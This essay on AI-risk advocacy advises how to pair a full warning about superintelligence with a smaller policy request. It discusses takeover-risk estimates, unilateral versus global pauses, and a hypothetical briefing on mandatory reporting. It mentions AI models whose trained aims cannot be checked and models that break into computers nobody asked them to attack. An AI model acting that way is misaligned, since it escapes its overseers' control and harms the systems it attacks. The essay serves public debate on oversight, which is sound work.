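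A few days later, Christiano made a much narrower request. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which might take six to 12 months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), theft matters so much because if China could steal a superintelligence while American companies were still developing it, those companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going badly wrong.

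Better security would not make superintelligence safe, and Christiano did not present it as a solution. He told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

His view of the danger has also changed. In 2023, he thought the risk was still low enough that a company or country with a good plan for detecting and reacting to growing danger could defensibly continue. In Toronto, he called the previous three to six months extremely alarming. An advocate who had good reasons for a small request in 2023 should check whether those reasons still hold.

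### Good reasons to ask for less

Several situations justify a smaller request, but few of them justify a milder warning.

| Situation | Statement of the danger | Goal | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate thinks the risk is moderate | Milder, because she believes it is | Often smaller | Often smaller |
| The official lacks the power to grant more | Full | Full | Something within his power |
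| The bill is at its final vote | Full | Full | A yes vote |
| The speaker's job limits what she can ask for | Full | One option among several, or a personal view | None, or a personal one |
| Nobody has designed the large measure | Full | In outline | Help with the design |
| The listener accepts the problem but rejects the remedy | Full | Full | A different kind of remedy |
| The measure would do harm if one country or company adopted it alone | Full | The joint version | Steps towards an agreement |

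An advocate who thinks the risk is moderate isn't holding anything back by asking for less. Ben Lorica, whose estimate is fairly low, would mislead people if he used Soares's language. But a moderate estimate can still justify a large request. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone with that estimate should work out what it would justify before asking only for annual reports. Even when the estimate is high, the largest measure may not be enough. One of Christiano's readers expected a strong international treaty to lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%.

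A state legislator can't sign a treaty with China, but he can vote for an audit law, hold a hearing, or write to his state's senators. An official who doesn't want to act may also claim that he lacks the power to. An advocate can check by asking him who does have the power and whether he will introduce her to them. An official who agrees with her should be happy to make the introduction.

In September 2024, Governor Newsom could only sign SB 1047 or veto it. Asking his office for a stronger bill that month meant asking for something he couldn't give, and might have made the existing bill look like a poor compromise. Legislators are in the same position at a final vote, when it is too late to amend the text. An advocate should then ask for support, and she can still call the bill a first step. But she may have to oppose a bill, even one she has worked on, if it would make her goal harder to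 reach, for example by overriding stricter state laws.

A British civil servant has to serve ministers impartially, so she can't campaign for a ban. But in her official advice she can tell the minister that some of the field's leading scientists think AI could kill everyone, and she can include a ban among the options, with an honest account of what each would achieve. The minister decides, so she makes no request of her own, but nothing in her job requires her to understate the danger. American charities may do only limited lobbying, but they can still describe the danger bluntly. Constantin notes that Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. That let him make a request of OpenAI without implying that the board agreed with him.

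Sometimes nobody has worked out what the large measure would involve. Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, declined to call for a pause at that point, arguing that one would help only if governments used it to build the institutions to manage AI afterwards. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from the same period, welcomed the public support that pause campaigners were building but criticized them for lacking "any sort of coherent policy position". In that situation, an advocate can outline her goal and ask for help working out the details, such as a hearing or money for legal drafting.

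This reason no longer applies once somebody has written a draft. Larsen worked at the Center for AI Policy, which published a complete licensing bill seven months after his essay. Since September 2026, Congress has also had the Sanders and Casar bill. An advocate can object to that bill's definition of superintelligence, but she can no longer say there is nothing to discuss.

Some officials believe the warning and reject only the remedy, unlike people who show solution aversion. A conservative senator might accept everything Christiano said in Toronto and still refuse to vote for a new federal agency. An advocate could instead ask him to support requiring AI companies to protect their models from foreign theft, which he would probably see as a matter of national security. She has no reason to play down the danger, since he already accepts it.

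### When one company or country pauses alone

A pause in only one country might do harm, even if a worldwide pause would help. In 2023, Christiano gave two reasons to doubt a pause on large training runs in the West alone. If chip factories kept working, companies would have much more computing power when the pause ended, and AI would catch up quickly. Development would also move to countries with laxer rules. An advocate who accepts this can keep a worldwide pause as her goal and ask for steps towards it, such as talks with China or research on how each side could check the other's data centres.

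Others think that pausing alone could be the first of those steps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

Alexander opposes a stricter position, which he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines it as requiring countries, as well as companies and their employees, to stop even if others keep racing. He objects that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

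His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, as he repeats in a later reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He recalls that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for a race. ChatGPT improved the odds, and he thinks they were right to put more effort into winning a pause but have since forgotten to prepare for not getting one. A campaign for a global pause needs public awareness and ways to verify a treaty, but it could ruin his backup plan if it also empties the safety teams at the careful companies.

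Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% with one. Without one, it is 50% if careful companies lead the race and 30% if they have dropped out. If the careful companies keep going, the chance of survival is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%. If they stop for good, they have to raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to about 47% to reach the same 58%.

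The result changes if the backup plan would probably fail. With survival chances of 10% and 5% instead of 50% and 30%, stopping permanently has to raise the chance of a global pause to about 25% to break even. Disagreement about whether companies should stop alone may therefore come mostly from different estimates of how likely the companies are to make superintelligence safe in a hurry.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that the backup plan therefore matters, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But Mowshowitz tentatively expects reasonable forms of stopping unilaterally to help the backup plan on balance, and he thinks it's obvious that resignations raise awareness. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic supports the claim about awareness, since it helped start Senate negotiations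 over a safety bill.

Geoffrey Irving, a veteran AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It moves staff to safety research and products rather than firing them, and resumes training if nobody follows. The company loses only part of its lead. If that loss lowers the chance of survival without a global pause from 50% to 45%, the chance of a global pause has to rise only from 20% to about 29% to break even. Irving's proposal also includes a plan for what happens if the race continues, so it isn't SURA as Alexander defined it.

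Irving also questions whether a conditional pause is easier for a company to accept than a plain one. An advocate might think of it as the more modest request, because the company promises to pause only if its rivals do. But the company then has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which Irving says companies don't tend to do. It would have to decide what counts as a pause at a rival whose research is secret, and whether that rival is cheating. Suppose three rivals have all stopped, and the company has an independent 80% chance of being convinced about each. It will be convinced about all three only about 51% of the time, so it may well keep going even though its rivals have kept their word.

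A company that pauses on its own terms can define the pause to fit its existing teams. In Irving's version, ambiguous evidence still affects when the company restarts, but not whether it stops.

The events of autumn 2026 fit Irving's view fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training without waiting for a joint agreement, while the coordinated limits that Amodei proposed still depended on other companies. But a delay of a few months is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, so it doesn't show that either company would accept one. Before an advocate offers a company a conditional pause as the easy option, she should ask the people who would carry it out whether it is easier.

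### A briefing that joins a full warning to a small request

The advocate from the first example sees a one-in-five chance that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and thinks only an international ban would be enough. In early 2027, she has twenty minutes with a Republican senator who dislikes new federal agencies. She wants him to co-sponsor an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would require AI companies to tell the government within 72 hours if one of their models breaks into computers that nobody asked it to attack.

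She begins with people he has more reason to trust than her. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, says nobody knows how to make sure superintelligence stays under control. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that if companies keep going at full speed, there is about a 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years. She then gives her own figure and says many experts would give a lower one. She explains that developers can't reliably check what aims their training has produced, and describes the attack on Hugging Face. Before she mentions any remedy, she asks him what he thinks.

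He says it worries him, but he won't vote for another bureaucracy.

"I think we need an international ban on superintelligence, with inspections," she says. "I'm not asking you for that today." She tells him that the amendment wouldn't require any company to stop building anything, but that he would hear about the next attack within three days, even if it hurt nobody.

He asks why someone who thinks everyone might die is asking him for paperwork. She says she would ask for the ban this afternoon if he would sponsor it. The amendment could pass this year without a new agency, and the reports would help him judge whether she is right about the rest. He agrees to read the text and says it will be good to get this problem settled. She tells him that it won't be settled, and that she will be back about the ban whether or not the amendment passes.

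She leaves a single page with his staff. It gives her estimate of the danger, then the ban, then the amendment, so that an aide who missed the meeting won't mistake the amendment for her goal. On her way out, she asks the senator which of his colleagues on the Foreign Relations Committee would listen to the case for a treaty.
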